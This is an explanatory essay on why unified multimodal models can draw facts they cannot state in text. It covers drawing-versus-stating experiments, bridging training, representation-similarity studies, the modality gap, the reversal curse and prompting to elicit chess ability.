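A_text = (number stated correctly) / N

A_vis = (number drawn correctly) / N

accessibility gap = A_vis − A_text

SenseNova-U1 drew 214 of the 350 facts correctly and stated 70. Its visual accessibility was 61.1% and its textual accessibility 20.0%, a gap of 41.1 percentage points.

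After training on pictures, the models had the scores shown in the table, with the drawing score followed by the text score. GLM-Omni is an in-house model from Z.AI, the company where several of the researchers worked.

| Fact | Guessing | BAGEL: drawn / stated | GLM-Omni: drawn / stated | SenseNova-U1: drawn / stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font colour | 16.7% | 20% / 14% | 70% / 16% | 32% / 20% |
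| Number of objects | 25% | 42% / 14% | 46% / 24% | 34% / 32% |
| Jersey number | 0% | 4% / 0% | 72% / 2% | 88% / 0% |
| Badge shape | 20% | 58% / 10% | 88% / 20% | 98% / 20% |
| Larger country | 50% | 60% / 24% | 24% / 40% | 98% / 68% |
| Flag stripes | 0% | 0% / 0% | 62% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Book title | 0% | 36% / 0% | 16% / 0% | 78% / 0% |
| Average | 16.0% | 31.4% / 8.9% | 54.0% / 14.6% | 61.1% / 20.0% |

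Li and colleagues conclude that some knowledge passed directly from the pictures into text. The averages give little support for this, because two of the three models did worse than guessing. The third, SenseNova-U1, got 70 answers right, where guessing would get about 56. Nine of those 14 extra correct answers came from the map questions, where it got 34 out of 50 and guessing would get 25. Guessing would do that well only about once in 130 attempts. But three models were tested on four categories with a fixed set of answers, which gave twelve chances for such a result. The probability of getting at least one by guessing is roughly one in eleven, so the map score is a hint of direct transfer in one model and one category.

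However, the comparison with guessing may be too strict, because it assumes that the guesser knows the possible answers, such as the six font colours. A model that hasn't learned them may answer "purple", which is never right, so it could score below the guessing rate even if it had learned a little. A better comparison would be a model trained on the same pictures with the facts shuffled among the items. It would learn the range of answers but not which one belongs to which item.

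The evidence that the models had stored facts they couldn't state is much stronger, and SenseNova-U1's jersey numbers are the best example. But drawing had two advantages in these tests. The researchers reused captions from the training data as drawing prompts, while the text questions were new to the models in this condition. The captions also describe whole scenes, such as a jersey hanging over a blue velvet armchair. Drawing from them is a little like completing a biography in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, and it may be easier than using the fact in a new context.

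The marking was also more lenient for drawings. A name or title in a picture could have up to three wrong letters, depending on its length, while typed answers could differ from the correct answer only in capitals and punctuation. This could inflate the gap for countries and book titles, but it can't explain the jersey result, because those numbers had to be exactly right in both tests.

In several categories the models could not draw the facts either. BAGEL and SenseNova-U1 drew none of the flags correctly, so they may have failed to describe the stripes because they never learned them. BAGEL also drew only two of the 50 jersey numbers correctly. A small gap between a model's drawing and text scores can therefore mean that it failed both tests, and the gap is informative only where drawing succeeded. On the maps, GLM-Omni did better in text than in pictures, with 40% against 24%. But 40%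 is below what guessing would score, and a drawing counted as correct only if it also included both countries' names.

### Teaching with other items

Li and colleagues added bridging examples to the training to see whether the models could then reach the stored facts. They split the items in each category in half. For each item in one half, they also trained the models on ten text questions with answers, such as questions about the shape of a badge. They then tested the models on the other half, whose facts had still appeared only in pictures.

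Li and colleagues also tested a condition they call interleaved alignment. They added examples in which the model had to start reasoning, draw the item, describe what the drawing showed and then answer. During testing, the model still had to answer directly, without drawing.

| Training | BAGEL | GLM-Omni | SenseNova-U1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 8.9% | 14.6% | 20.0% |
| Pictures, plus text questions about other items | 15.4% | 12.6% | 28.0% |
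| The same, plus interleaved examples about other items | 17.1% | 26.9% | 28.6% |

The first row covers all 350 facts and the others cover only the 175 facts in the test half, so small differences between them are not reliable.

Text questions alone raised SenseNova-U1's score from 20% to 68% on badge shapes and from 68% to 100% on maps. A model that knew the five possible badge shapes and guessed would get only 20%, so SenseNova-U1 must have used what it had learned from the pictures. None of the extra questions concerned the badges in the test, so this is conditional access.

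This did not work for every kind of fact. After training on text questions, all three models still missed every jersey number and book title in the test half. They had learned how to answer such questions, since they got 72% of the numbers and 76–96% of the titles right when they had seen the answers in text.

Interleaved examples raised the average for all three models, but only GLM-Omni improved substantially. It gained 25 correct answers out of 175 compared with text questions alone, while BAGEL gained three and SenseNova-U1 gained one. GLM-Omni's score rose from 12% to 64% on badge shapes and from 0% to 40% on flag stripes.

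To find out what had helped GLM-Omni, Li and colleagues trained it again on the same interleaved examples but masked the image loss, so it was no longer penalised for errors in the images. The model still received the drawings and still had to learn the text around them. Its average fell from 26.9% to 13.7%, close to its score with text questions alone. For this model, the benefit seems to have come from practising the drawing within the answer, rather than just seeing pictures next to answers. The researchers ran this comparison only on GLM-Omni, and it is unclear whether the other models would show the same effect, since interleaved examples had hardly helped them.

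A model tends to be able to state the facts it can draw, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. After interleaved training, SenseNova-U1 correctly answered 44% of the questions about facts it drew correctly and 8% of those about facts it drew wrongly. These figures combine all seven categories, and the model was good at both drawing and stating shapes and sizes but could do neither with flags. These differences could produce most of the pattern even if, within each category, being able to draw a fact made the model no more likely to state it correctly.

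### Drawing before answering

The interleaved training also let the models draw during the test. Each model drew the item, inspected its drawing and then answered. This raised the average from 17.1% to 20.6% for BAGEL, from 26.9% to 41.1% for GLM-Omni and from 28.6% to 34.9% for SenseNova-U1.

The jersey numbers are the clearest case. All three models failed on every number in the test half when they answered directly. When they drew the jersey first, BAGEL got 4% right, SenseNova-U1 20% and GLM-Omni 36%. Guessing among a hundred numbers would get about 1%. In an example from Li and colleagues, a player called Dulmark has the number 31. Asked directly, SenseNova-U1 described a jersey with his name across the shoulders and gave the number as 69. When it drew the jersey first, the drawing showed 31 and the model answered correctly.

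Whether this counts as recall in text depends on whether it matters how the model reaches the answer. The complete process meets the definition of cross-modal recall, because the model answered a typed question in text without being given a picture, so the number must have come from its weights. It also gives users the answer they wanted. But the model first recalls the number as a picture, which is how it learned it, and then reads the number from that picture. Neither step requires a direct route from the name "Dulmark" to the word "31". Similarly, a person who can't say how many windows their house has may find out by picturing each room and counting. They remember the house, but they did not have the number ready to state.

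In this comparison, a correct answer after drawing first is strong evidence that the model has stored a fact, but no evidence that it can reach that fact through text alone. A developer who switches off image output, or checks a model's knowledge only with direct questions, would miss facts that the model can't reach through text alone.

Drawing first is also less reliable than the original drawing scores suggest. SenseNova-U1 drew 88% of the jersey numbers correctly from training captions, but scored only 20% when it drew a picture before answering a question. It may have drawn the wrong number when given a question instead of a familiar caption, or misread its own drawings. The additional training may also have changed its drawing. All three models still scored zero on book titles.

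These models had practised drawing other items and then reading the drawings, so the improvement doesn't come from a prompt alone. Telling ChatGPT to visualise the film posters, without such practice or a drawing, had not helped much with its modal aphasia. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show whether the practice or the drawing caused the improvement.

### Removing a concept and teaching it again

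The relearning test needs a different design, and researchers at Meta used one in August 2026. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* uses computer-generated scenes of one to seven simple objects, such as a green cube to the left of a red sphere. The researchers made about a million scenes for training and used each one for drawing from a caption, writing a caption and answering questions about the image.

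Because a program generated the scenes, the researchers could remove a single concept, such as yellow, from one part of the training. In some runs, the model never had to draw anything yellow but still learned to describe and answer questions about yellow objects. In others, it learned to draw yellow objects, but its training in understanding images included no captions or questions that mentioned yellow. One comparison model encountered yellow in both parts of the training and another in neither. The researchers did the same for other colours and for shapes, sizes, positions and numbers of objects, and they used 100 test items for each concept.

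In these tests, the model receives a scene with a yellow triangle and must answer the question "What is the color of the triangle?" Unlike in the jersey questions, the object is in the input, so the model doesn't have to recall a fact about it. But it lacks practice in giving "yellow" as an answer.

Colours and shapes did not transfer between understanding and drawing in either direction. For example, a model that could draw yellow objects from captions was no better at naming the colour than one that had never encountered yellow, and being able to name yellow did not help a model draw it. More abstract concepts transferred partly from understanding to drawing. A model that had only answered questions about positions was somewhat better at drawing objects in the right positions than one without that training. Only the number of objects transferred from drawing to understanding, and only slightly.

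Throughout its training, the model had drawn, described and answered questions about red, blue and green objects. These tasks were in effect bridging examples for other colours, yet they did not help with yellow. The bridging examples in Knowledge Transfer Probing did help with badge shapes, possibly because the model had to match a new badge with the word "triangle", which it had already given as an answer for other badges. With yellow, the answer itself was new. This explanation would also fit the failure with book titles, since each title belongs to one book. It doesn't fit GLM-Omni's font colours. The model drew 70% of them correctly, but after interleaved training it named only 24%, although the possible answers were six ordinary colour words.

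The Meta researchers then tested whether learning to draw a concept helped a model learn to name it later. They took the models that had learned to draw a colour or shape but not to name it, and fine-tuned them for 2,000 steps on data that included the missing concept. They tested them every 200 steps and compared them with the model that had never encountered the concept.

Models that had already learned to draw a concept learned to answer questions about it much faster. Their accuracy, averaged over the learning period, was between 13 and 27 percentage points higher for all the colours and shapes tested, including red, yellow, cylinders and spheres. Models that had first learned to name a colour were no faster at learning to draw it, and those that had learned to name a shape were only slightly faster.

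This shows that a model can score zero and still have learned something useful. The models learned something specific to yellow by drawing it, since the comparison model had the same training with the other colours. Plantinga and colleagues added a similar control by using a related language. It is harder to tell what the models learned. The Meta researchers think that drawing forces a model to represent fine visual detail, which it can later connect with words. But a model that learns to draw yellow objects from captions also reads the word "yellow", which the comparison model never sees in this training. Familiarity with the word could explain some of the advantage. Training a model to draw yellow objects from captions that never mention their colour would separate the two explanations.

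The experiments also used a single random seed, so they don't show how much the learning curves would vary between training runs. The measure is average accuracy during relearning, not the time saved, so it can't be converted into Ebbinghaus's savings or into a share of the concept that the model had retained.

Relearning changes the model, so success afterward doesn't show that a better prompt could have drawn out the answer beforehand. In this case, the fine-tuning data included yellow objects and the word "yellow". For the jerseys, a useful version of the test would be to teach one copy of the model the true numbers of a group of players and another copy false numbers for the same players. If the first copy learned faster, the weights must already have held something about the true numbers that could help with answers in text.

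## Why shared weights do not give shared access

It seems odd that a unified model can draw Arvenbrock's number and fail to state it, because one network produces both the drawing and the answer. The expectation that it should manage both rests on an argument in three steps:

1. Text and images pass through the same network, so whatever the model learns from either changes the same weights.
2. Inside the network, a picture and a description of the same thing produce similar patterns of numbers.
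3. Knowledge that the model gains from pictures is therefore available when it answers in text, and the other way round.

Some unified models use partly separate weights for images and text, but even fully shared weights would not be enough to let a model put into words what it learned from images. A printed phone book stores every name and number in one place, yet someone who has only a number must search through the book to find the name. The argument for shared access therefore depends on how similarly the model represents pictures and words, and on whether that similarity lets it describe what it learned to draw.

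### How similar pictures and words are inside a model

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that as models grow, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they train on.

To test this, Huh and colleagues compared models that had trained only on images with models that had trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten captions that the language model represented most similarly. They then averaged the overlap between the two lists:

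agreement = (number of shared neighbours) / 10

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models. But the agreement score reached only 0.16, which means the models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Unrelated representations would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

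*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) narrowed the claim. It showed that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. To correct for this, the researchers shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions and measured the scores produced by chance. After the correction, most of the convergence in the overall layout of the representations disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

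*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. Among only 1,024 items, the closest match to a picture of a car may be a quite different car, so the vision model and the language model can easily pick the same one. In a much larger collection, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, agreement about the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that worked in the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections.

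Agreement between pictures and text held steady only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all items, which tests whether two models recognise the same broad categories. This is a serious limit for facts like Arvenbrock's number, because two jerseys that differ only in their numbers belong to the same broad category. More detailed captions improved the match, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words.

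Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in general terms in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The Platonic hypothesis claims agreement by a very strict criterion, but its evidence is shared neighbours, which is one of the weaker criteria. Even among language models, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that representations agree mainly in the layers that process the input, and that this agreement does not extend to the computation that turns the input into an answer. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones, so some of the similarity comes from their common design.

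These comparisons all involve separate models. The best evidence for similarity within one model comes from Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*. They gave 1,000 photographs and their captions to the models LLaVA and Chameleon. In both, a photograph's representation was closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. Neither model was trained specifically to make the representations of matching pictures and captions similar.

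Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model uses this similarity. They showed Chameleon images with two colours, replaced its internal representation of one colour with numbers taken from the word for a third, and asked which colours the image contained. For a red and blue image, for example, they could replace the representation of red with numbers from the word "green". With the best choice of layer, Chameleon named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 cases. It could not succeed just by repeating the inserted word, because it also had to name the untouched colour.

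This is strong evidence that a word can stand in for part of a picture inside the model, at least for the four colours in the test. It supports the idea that a model has a shared representation of what it sees and reads. But Chameleon had the picture in its input, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can put into words what it has learned to draw.

### The modality gap

Some of the best-known evidence against a full overlap comes from CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. It has one network for images and another for text. Contrastive training moves the representations of matching images and captions closer together and those of mismatched ones further apart.

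Despite this training, images and text end up in separate regions of the space they are supposed to share. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, named this the modality gap. Role, Meyer and Amblard (2025), in *Fill the Gap*, measured how it affects searches of a mixed collection of 2,500 photographs and their captions. When they searched with a photograph, CLIP's top result was always another photograph. The first caption appeared at rank 2,474 on average, behind nearly all the other photographs. Two newer models, SigLIP and LLM2CLIP, also strongly favoured results in the same modality as the query. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reports that CLIP-style models often still have a pronounced gap.

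Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues argued that the two networks start out in different regions because of their random initial weights and that contrastive training keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) describes a simulation in which a gap formed even without the difference in starting positions or other suspected causes, which suggests that contrastive training itself creates the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other proposed causes, including too little training and pairs in which the image and the text contain different amounts of information.

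The gap is weaker evidence against shared access than it looks. CLIP's two networks do not share weights, so the gap cannot show what happens when weights are shared. Two separate regions can also have the same internal arrangement, like two copies of a map side by side on a table. Role and colleagues removed most of the search bias without retraining CLIP, by recalculating the positions of images and captions from the similarities between them. In one version, searches with a photograph returned another photograph first only about twice as often as a caption. CLIP therefore already contained much of the information needed to match pictures with text, despite the gap.

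It is less clear how much of CLIP's representation images and text share. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted its 1,024 output numbers by whether images or text activated them more strongly. They list only 44 as shared in their table, but describe the shared ones as the majority elsewhere in the paper. Removing the 426 that images activated more strongly lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, but removing 426 at random lowered it to 75.7%. That 0.7-point difference is too small to support a sharp division between numbers for images and numbers for text.

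### Identical content, different answers

Models can treat pictures and text differently even when both contain the same words. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, December 2025) tested 15 models on the same questions presented as text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture of the two. Each model also had to transcribe the picture. The main scores include only questions whose letters and digits the model transcribed perfectly, so simple misreading cannot explain the differences between formats.

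GPT-5-mini was the most consistent, with the same answer in all three forms for 90.7% of the questions. A small DeepSeek model was the least consistent, at 6.6%. The low scores partly reflect weak ability, because a model that cannot solve a problem may give three different wrong answers. But GPT-5-mini also failed in at least one form on 8.7% of the questions it solved in another form.

Van Sprang and colleagues wrote new systems of equations that used few symbols and could not have appeared in training data. GPT-4o-mini transcribed all of them correctly. It solved 65% of them as text and 62% as pictures, but gave the same answer in all three forms tested only 39% of the time. A model can therefore be about as accurate on pictures as on text and still answer many individual questions differently.

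Some of this inconsistency has causes other than crossing between modalities. Any small change to the input can make a long calculation go wrong. The resolution and colour of the pictures also affected performance, even when the model had read the text correctly, so two pictures of the same question can lead to different answers. However, van Sprang and colleagues found that models with more similar representations of matching text and pictures tended to be more consistent. This fits the idea that dissimilar representations cause inconsistency, but better models may simply do well on both measures.

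In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (September 2026), Lee, Yoon and Kim found that a document's form can affect whether a model accepts its content. They asked 13 models questions without a supporting document and kept the questions that a model answered the same way five times. They then gave the model a passage contradicting its answer, either as text or as a picture of the text, and measured how often it adopted the passage's answer.

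Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed a passage shown as a picture about 2.5 times as often as the same passage given as text on one set of questions, and about 1.6 times as often on the other. Misreading cannot easily explain this, because a model that had trouble reading the picture should follow it less often. Most of the open models showed only small differences, and the LLaVA models followed text more often. Lee and colleagues also gave the models a text and a picture that contradicted both each other and the models' own answers. On one set of questions, changing the order of the text and picture changed which one 8 of the 13 models preferred.

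In *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, Cho and Park (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements inside three models that accept text, images and sound. They used matched sound and image versions of multiple-choice questions. They found a small set of numbers in the model's internal state just before it answered that showed which letter it was about to choose. A separate set helped predict whether its answers to the two versions would differ.

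Changing the numbers that revealed the answer altered 83–100% of answers at the strongest setting, while changing those that predicted disagreement had no more effect than changing random ones. Cho and Park could also create disagreement by changing the answer-related numbers for only one modality. This is almost inevitable, since pushing one of two matching answers towards another letter makes them differ, and it does not show what causes disagreements when nobody intervenes.

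Information that a researcher can read from a model's internal state may play no part in the model's answer. Likewise, if a model's representations of a picture and its caption are similar, the model may not use that similarity when it answers. The colour experiment by Wu and colleagues is therefore better evidence than similarity scores alone.

All three studies concern content in the prompt, so they do not test whether a model can recall something from training when the source is no longer present. They show that a shared network can treat the same content differently depending on its form, so shared weights and similar representations do not guarantee shared access. Why recall fails is a separate question, and the way models are trained suggests an answer.

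### What one training step changes

Suppose a unified model produces pictures one token at a time, as Janus-Pro does. It trains on the caption "a photo of Arvenbrock's jersey", followed by the picture's tokens. At one point, the correct next token, v, draws part of the 1 in the number 10, and the model gives v a probability of 0.02.

1. From the caption and the picture tokens so far, the network computes a final representation, h.
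2. Every token t in the vocabulary, whether it is a piece of a picture or a word, has its own list of numbers, u_t. The network multiplies each number in u_t by the matching number in h and adds up the results. This gives the token's score, u_t · h.
3. The network converts all the scores into probabilities. The penalty for giving v a probability of 0.02 is −log(0.02), or about 3.9.
4. Training changes the lists of numbers to reduce the penalty. With a step size of η, the changes are

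new u_v = u_v + η(1 − p_v)h

new u_t = u_t − ηp_t h, for every other token t

Real training takes small steps, but a large one makes the effect easier to see. If η times the squared length of h is 2, the score of v rises by 2 × 0.98, or 1.96. Its probability rises from 0.02 to about 0.13, and the penalty falls to about 2.1. The model is now more likely to draw this part of the number after this caption.

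The word "10" is also in the vocabulary. But a word is extremely unlikely in the middle of a picture, so its probability p_t is almost zero and its list of numbers barely changes.

Now a user types "What number is on Arvenbrock's jersey?" and the network computes a new final representation, q. The training step has changed the score of the picture token v after this question by η(1 − p_v)(h · q), but has hardly changed the score of the word "10". If the question and the caption produce similar representations, the model becomes a little more likely to respond with a piece of the picture, but no more likely to respond with the word.

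When a new input resembles one from training, the model therefore carries over only the output it has learned to produce. This would explain why performance falls less when the input changes between training and test than when the output changes.

The example is simplified, because real training also changes the layers that compute h and q. Those changes can affect the answer in text. For a small step, the effect is approximately

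change in log p("10" after the question) ≈ η(g_picture · g_word)

Here g_picture is the direction in which to change the model's weights to make the correct picture token more likely after the caption, and g_word is the direction that makes the word "10" more likely after the question. Learning to draw the number also helps the model state it if the two directions point partly the same way, but has no effect on the written answer if they are at right angles.

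Training on the picture does not directly align these directions. They may still align if, for example, the network already uses some of the same weights to draw a digit and to name it. Models that create pictures by removing noise are trained with a different penalty, but it also depends only on the picture.

Bridging examples train the model to produce both pictures and words for the same items, which can supply the missing connection between the two. If the model uses that connection for other items, it can state facts that it has only ever drawn. This would explain why training on questions about some invented badges helped SenseNova-U1 name the shapes of others. It does not explain why similar training failed for jersey numbers, so the account still gives no way to predict which connections will generalise.

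### Facts that work in only one direction

Text-only models have the same problem, and in them it can't be caused by a difference between pictures and words. Berglund and colleagues named it the reversal curse in 2023. They fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". The models then failed to answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?"

The training step explains this the same way it explains the jersey example. Training on the sentence raises the probability of "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", but it does not directly raise the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after a question about who composed Abyssal Melodies. A model with the sentence in its prompt can easily answer the question because it only has to find the name in the text.

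Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. GPT-5 had a much smaller gap in the study by Calderon and colleagues, which suggests that newer models do better on reverse questions, although the tests are not directly comparable.

This progress does not show that models now learn facts in both directions from a single statement, because large collections of text state many real facts in both directions, and reasoning can help a model find a name it cannot produce immediately. Invented facts are a better test because researchers control which direction appears in training. When Wen and colleagues gave Gemma 3 the names of invented people and asked for their favourite numbers, it nearly always failed.

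A model can also fail to recall a fact it has learned when the question follows the same order as the training text. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the biographies and the questions both went from the person to the fact. Models trained on only one biography per person could rarely answer, while those trained on varied versions nearly always could. The models had the same kind of architecture and the same facts to learn, so changing how the training text presented those facts was enough to change whether the models could answer.

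### Why a picture is a worse cue than a name

A model can also have trouble recalling a fact it learned from text when it is asked about a picture. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) showed vision-language models pictures and asked questions about their subjects, such as which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in. They kept only the questions whose subject the model could identify from the picture. They then compared the model's answers with those of a language model that was given the subject's name in text. In most cases, this was the language model that the vision-language model was built from.

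Of the 14 models, 11 did worse with the picture. Each model answered 1,000 questions, so chance could explain the smallest drops, of two or three percentage points, but not the largest, of up to 18 points. The table also shows the results when Venhoff and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step before answering.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
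|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-Large | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Venhoff and colleagues attribute the large drops to the order of computation. Earlier research had found that language models begin to retrieve facts about a subject in their early layers, while they process its name. A vision-language model first has to identify the subject in a picture. If it does so only in later layers, it has already passed the layers that would normally retrieve the facts.

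Cohen and colleagues had earlier also attributed the problem to timing. They found that the picture stops influencing LLaVA-1.5-7B after the middle layers, and suggested that too few layers remain to retrieve the fact. Venhoff and colleagues instead argue that the model starts retrieval too late to use the early layers where it normally begins.

Simple classifiers could not reliably identify the subject of a picture from the early layers of three LLaVA models, but did much better from the middle layers onwards. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which showed little or no loss, the classifiers could identify the subject from the early layers too. The models therefore differ in how early the subject can be identified, but this does not show that the delay causes the wrong answers.

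To test the cause, the researchers chose questions that a LLaVA model answered incorrectly when shown a picture, but that its original language model answered correctly when given the name of what was pictured. They recorded the output of some of the language model's early layers as it processed the name, then inserted that output into the LLaVA model. On average, this corrected 35% of the wrong answers. Inserting the same output at random positions corrected 16%, so the position mattered.

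The researchers also tried moving LLaVA's own later representations back to earlier layers, which gave the model another chance to use them. This corrected only 13% of the errors. If the only problem were that usable information arrived too late, moving it earlier should have helped more. LLaVA's representation of the subject may therefore also be in a form that the early layers cannot use well.

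When a model reasons step by step, it can write "Perito Moreno Glacier" and then process those words from its first layer, just as it would a name in the question. This reasoning eliminated GPT-4o's disadvantage and almost eliminated Pixtral-Large's. Both models had the facts and could retrieve them once they had named the subject. LLaVA-1.5-7B did not benefit, partly because reasoning often made its answers less well structured.

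This is easier than stating Arvenbrock's number, because the models had learned the facts from text and had to answer in text. Only the cue was in a different modality. Writing down the glacier's name gives the model a familiar cue, but writing down Arvenbrock's name adds nothing because the question already contains it.

### Data, architecture or the order of computation

Gaps between modalities thus have three main explanations. Training may never have connected the fact with the kind of question users ask. The model's architecture may keep images and text too far apart. Or the model may produce the necessary information only in a late layer, where it can no longer use it.

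The evidence is strongest for the role of data. Models that process only text show the same kind of failure in the reversal curse and the biography experiments, so the failure does not require separate machinery for images. In the biography experiments, changing the data also removed the failure. Data may not explain every gap between images and text, but any other explanation must also account for the failures in text-only models.

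Architecture is harder to judge because it usually changes together with the data. In the study by Venhoff and colleagues, models trained on images and text from the start generally lost less accuracy than those with an image encoder added later, but they had also trained on far more images. Qwen2.5-VL was an exception. Its developers added an image encoder to an existing language model, then trained the combination on more than four trillion tokens of multimodal data. The larger version did better with pictures than its original language model did with names. Adding an encoder later therefore doesn't always cause a large loss, although this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the additional data.

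The explanation based on the order of computation has direct experimental support, but mainly for LLaVA models that must recognise something in a picture before retrieving a fact about it. It cannot explain the jersey result in the same way, because the question gives Arvenbrock's name in text, which the model can process from the first layer. A related problem is that the model may work out the number only while it draws the jersey, which is too late if it has to answer straight away. This would fit the finding that models answered better when they drew the jersey first.

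The explanations can also work together. More training on pictures and text may teach a model to recognise pictures in earlier layers, so that the data improves recall by changing the order of computation. To test this, researchers could save copies of one model throughout its training on images. If recall improved as recognition moved to earlier layers, and artificially delaying recognition made recall worse again, the order of computation would be part of the explanation.

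Researchers could test the effect of architecture by training two models on the same data, one that shares all its weights between images and text and one that uses separate weights for some of the processing. If both drew the jersey numbers equally well but the model with shared weights was better at stating them, the difference would come from sharing weights. They could test the effect of the training data by keeping the model the same and changing only whether it learns to use a name to draw each person, to describe each person, or to do both for some people and only draw the others.

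The jersey also allows a more direct test of whether the number is stored in a form the model can use to write text. Researchers could record the model's internal state while it draws the 10 and insert that state as the model begins to answer the typed question. If the model then wrote "10", and wrote another player's number when given the state from that player's jersey, the part of the model that produces text would be able to use the stored information once it received it. If the answer stayed the same no matter which layer received the state, the model might hold the number in a form that works only for drawing.

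## Prompting as a way to recall a skill

Researchers can alter a model's internal state, but ordinary users can change only its prompt. In 2023, changing the prompt was enough to make ChatGPT much better at chess.

The improvement looks like elicitation, meaning that the prompt brought out an ability the model already had. But a prompt can help in three different ways:

- It can restore the format in which the model learned the skill. A model that learned chess from move lists may play better when it receives a move list than when it receives the same moves one at a time in a conversation.
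- It can make the model produce a useful intermediate step, such as writing down where the pieces stand before choosing a move.
- It can supply information that the model lacked, such as a warning that its queen is under attack.

Restoring a format and producing an intermediate step both count as recall because the knowledge that improves the answer comes from the model's weights. When the user supplies missing information, at least part of the improvement comes from that information.

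### Controls for the three roles

To test whether a format matters, a researcher can give the model the same moves in two layouts and change nothing else. Both prompts then contain the same information about the game.

If a prompt uses an intermediate step, the model has to write that step itself, because a step written by the researcher supplies information. It is also useful to compare the step with filler text of the same length, as Gekhman and colleagues did with "Let me think.", because the extra computation may improve the answer even when the content does not.

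A researcher can test whether a prompt supplies information by giving it to a similar model that never learned chess. If that model improves just as much, the information came from the prompt. Worked examples need another check because they show both what a good answer is and what form it should take. Replacing the good moves in the examples with random legal ones would test the effect of the form alone. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites earlier research in which even irrelevant examples improved models' answers, which suggests that the form can matter more than the content.

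In *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed* (2024), models chose between three candidate moves in each of 1,000 chess positions. GPT-4 chose correctly 37.4% of the time, barely better than guessing (33.3%). When the prompt also explained the tactics behind the moves, GPT-4's score rose to 61.7%, and that of OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview rose from 45.0% to 70.1%. Rewording the task made no significant difference. The improvement shows that these models could use tactical explanations supplied in the prompt, but it does not show that they could have worked out the tactics themselves.

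The distinction is less clear when a prompt contains something the model could in principle work out. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. When a blogger who writes as Prince removed these signs from the games given to a chess-trained model, the share of its moves that were legal fell by 41.7 percentage points. Removing the "x" that marks captures lowered it by only 9.5 points, from 99.1% to 89.6%.

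The plus sign marks a check, so this may not be only sensitivity to format. A player in check may only make moves that end the check. The move list already implies that the king is in check, but the model had apparently learned to rely on the sign instead of working this out. Fine-tuning on games without plus signs taught it to detect checks, so the original model lacked at least part of that skill.

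### ChatGPT's chess in 2023

The table compares three ways of asking a model for Black's second move. The model has access to the same moves in all three cases. The game record follows an example by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who also included a result line.

| Prompt | Instruction | Latest text the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | An ordinary request to play chess | `Nc3`, with the earlier moves in previous messages |
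| Specialised prompt | Play Black as a grandmaster, win quickly and reply only with the next move | `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3` |
| Game record | None | `[White "Garry Kasparov"] [Black "Magnus Carlsen"]` `[WhiteElo "2900"] [BlackElo "2800"]` `1. e4 e5 2. Nc3` |

The 2023 forum post *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* compared the specialised prompt with ordinary conversation. The experimenter played some games against ChatGPT and used Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, as the opponent in others. The results below are for GPT-3.5, the older of the two models tested, and the Elo ratings are rough estimates.

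| Opponent | With the specialised prompt | In conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter, using a strange opening | ChatGPT won on move 19 | No legal move by move 8 |
| Stockfish level 1 (about 850) | ChatGPT won on move 22 | No legal move by move 14 |
| Stockfish level 2 (about 950) | Illegal move on move 33, while far ahead | No game |
| Stockfish level 3 (about 1050) | Illegal move on move 20, with material even | No game |

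Six games are very few, but the experimenter included every GPT-3.5 game played. The strange opening also makes it unlikely that ChatGPT was just repeating a game from its training data. However, ChatGPT tried to capture its own queen in one game and to move a rook through its own pawn in another, and asking again did not help. The experimenter's conclusion that ChatGPT had "fully internalized the rules of chess" therefore goes too far.

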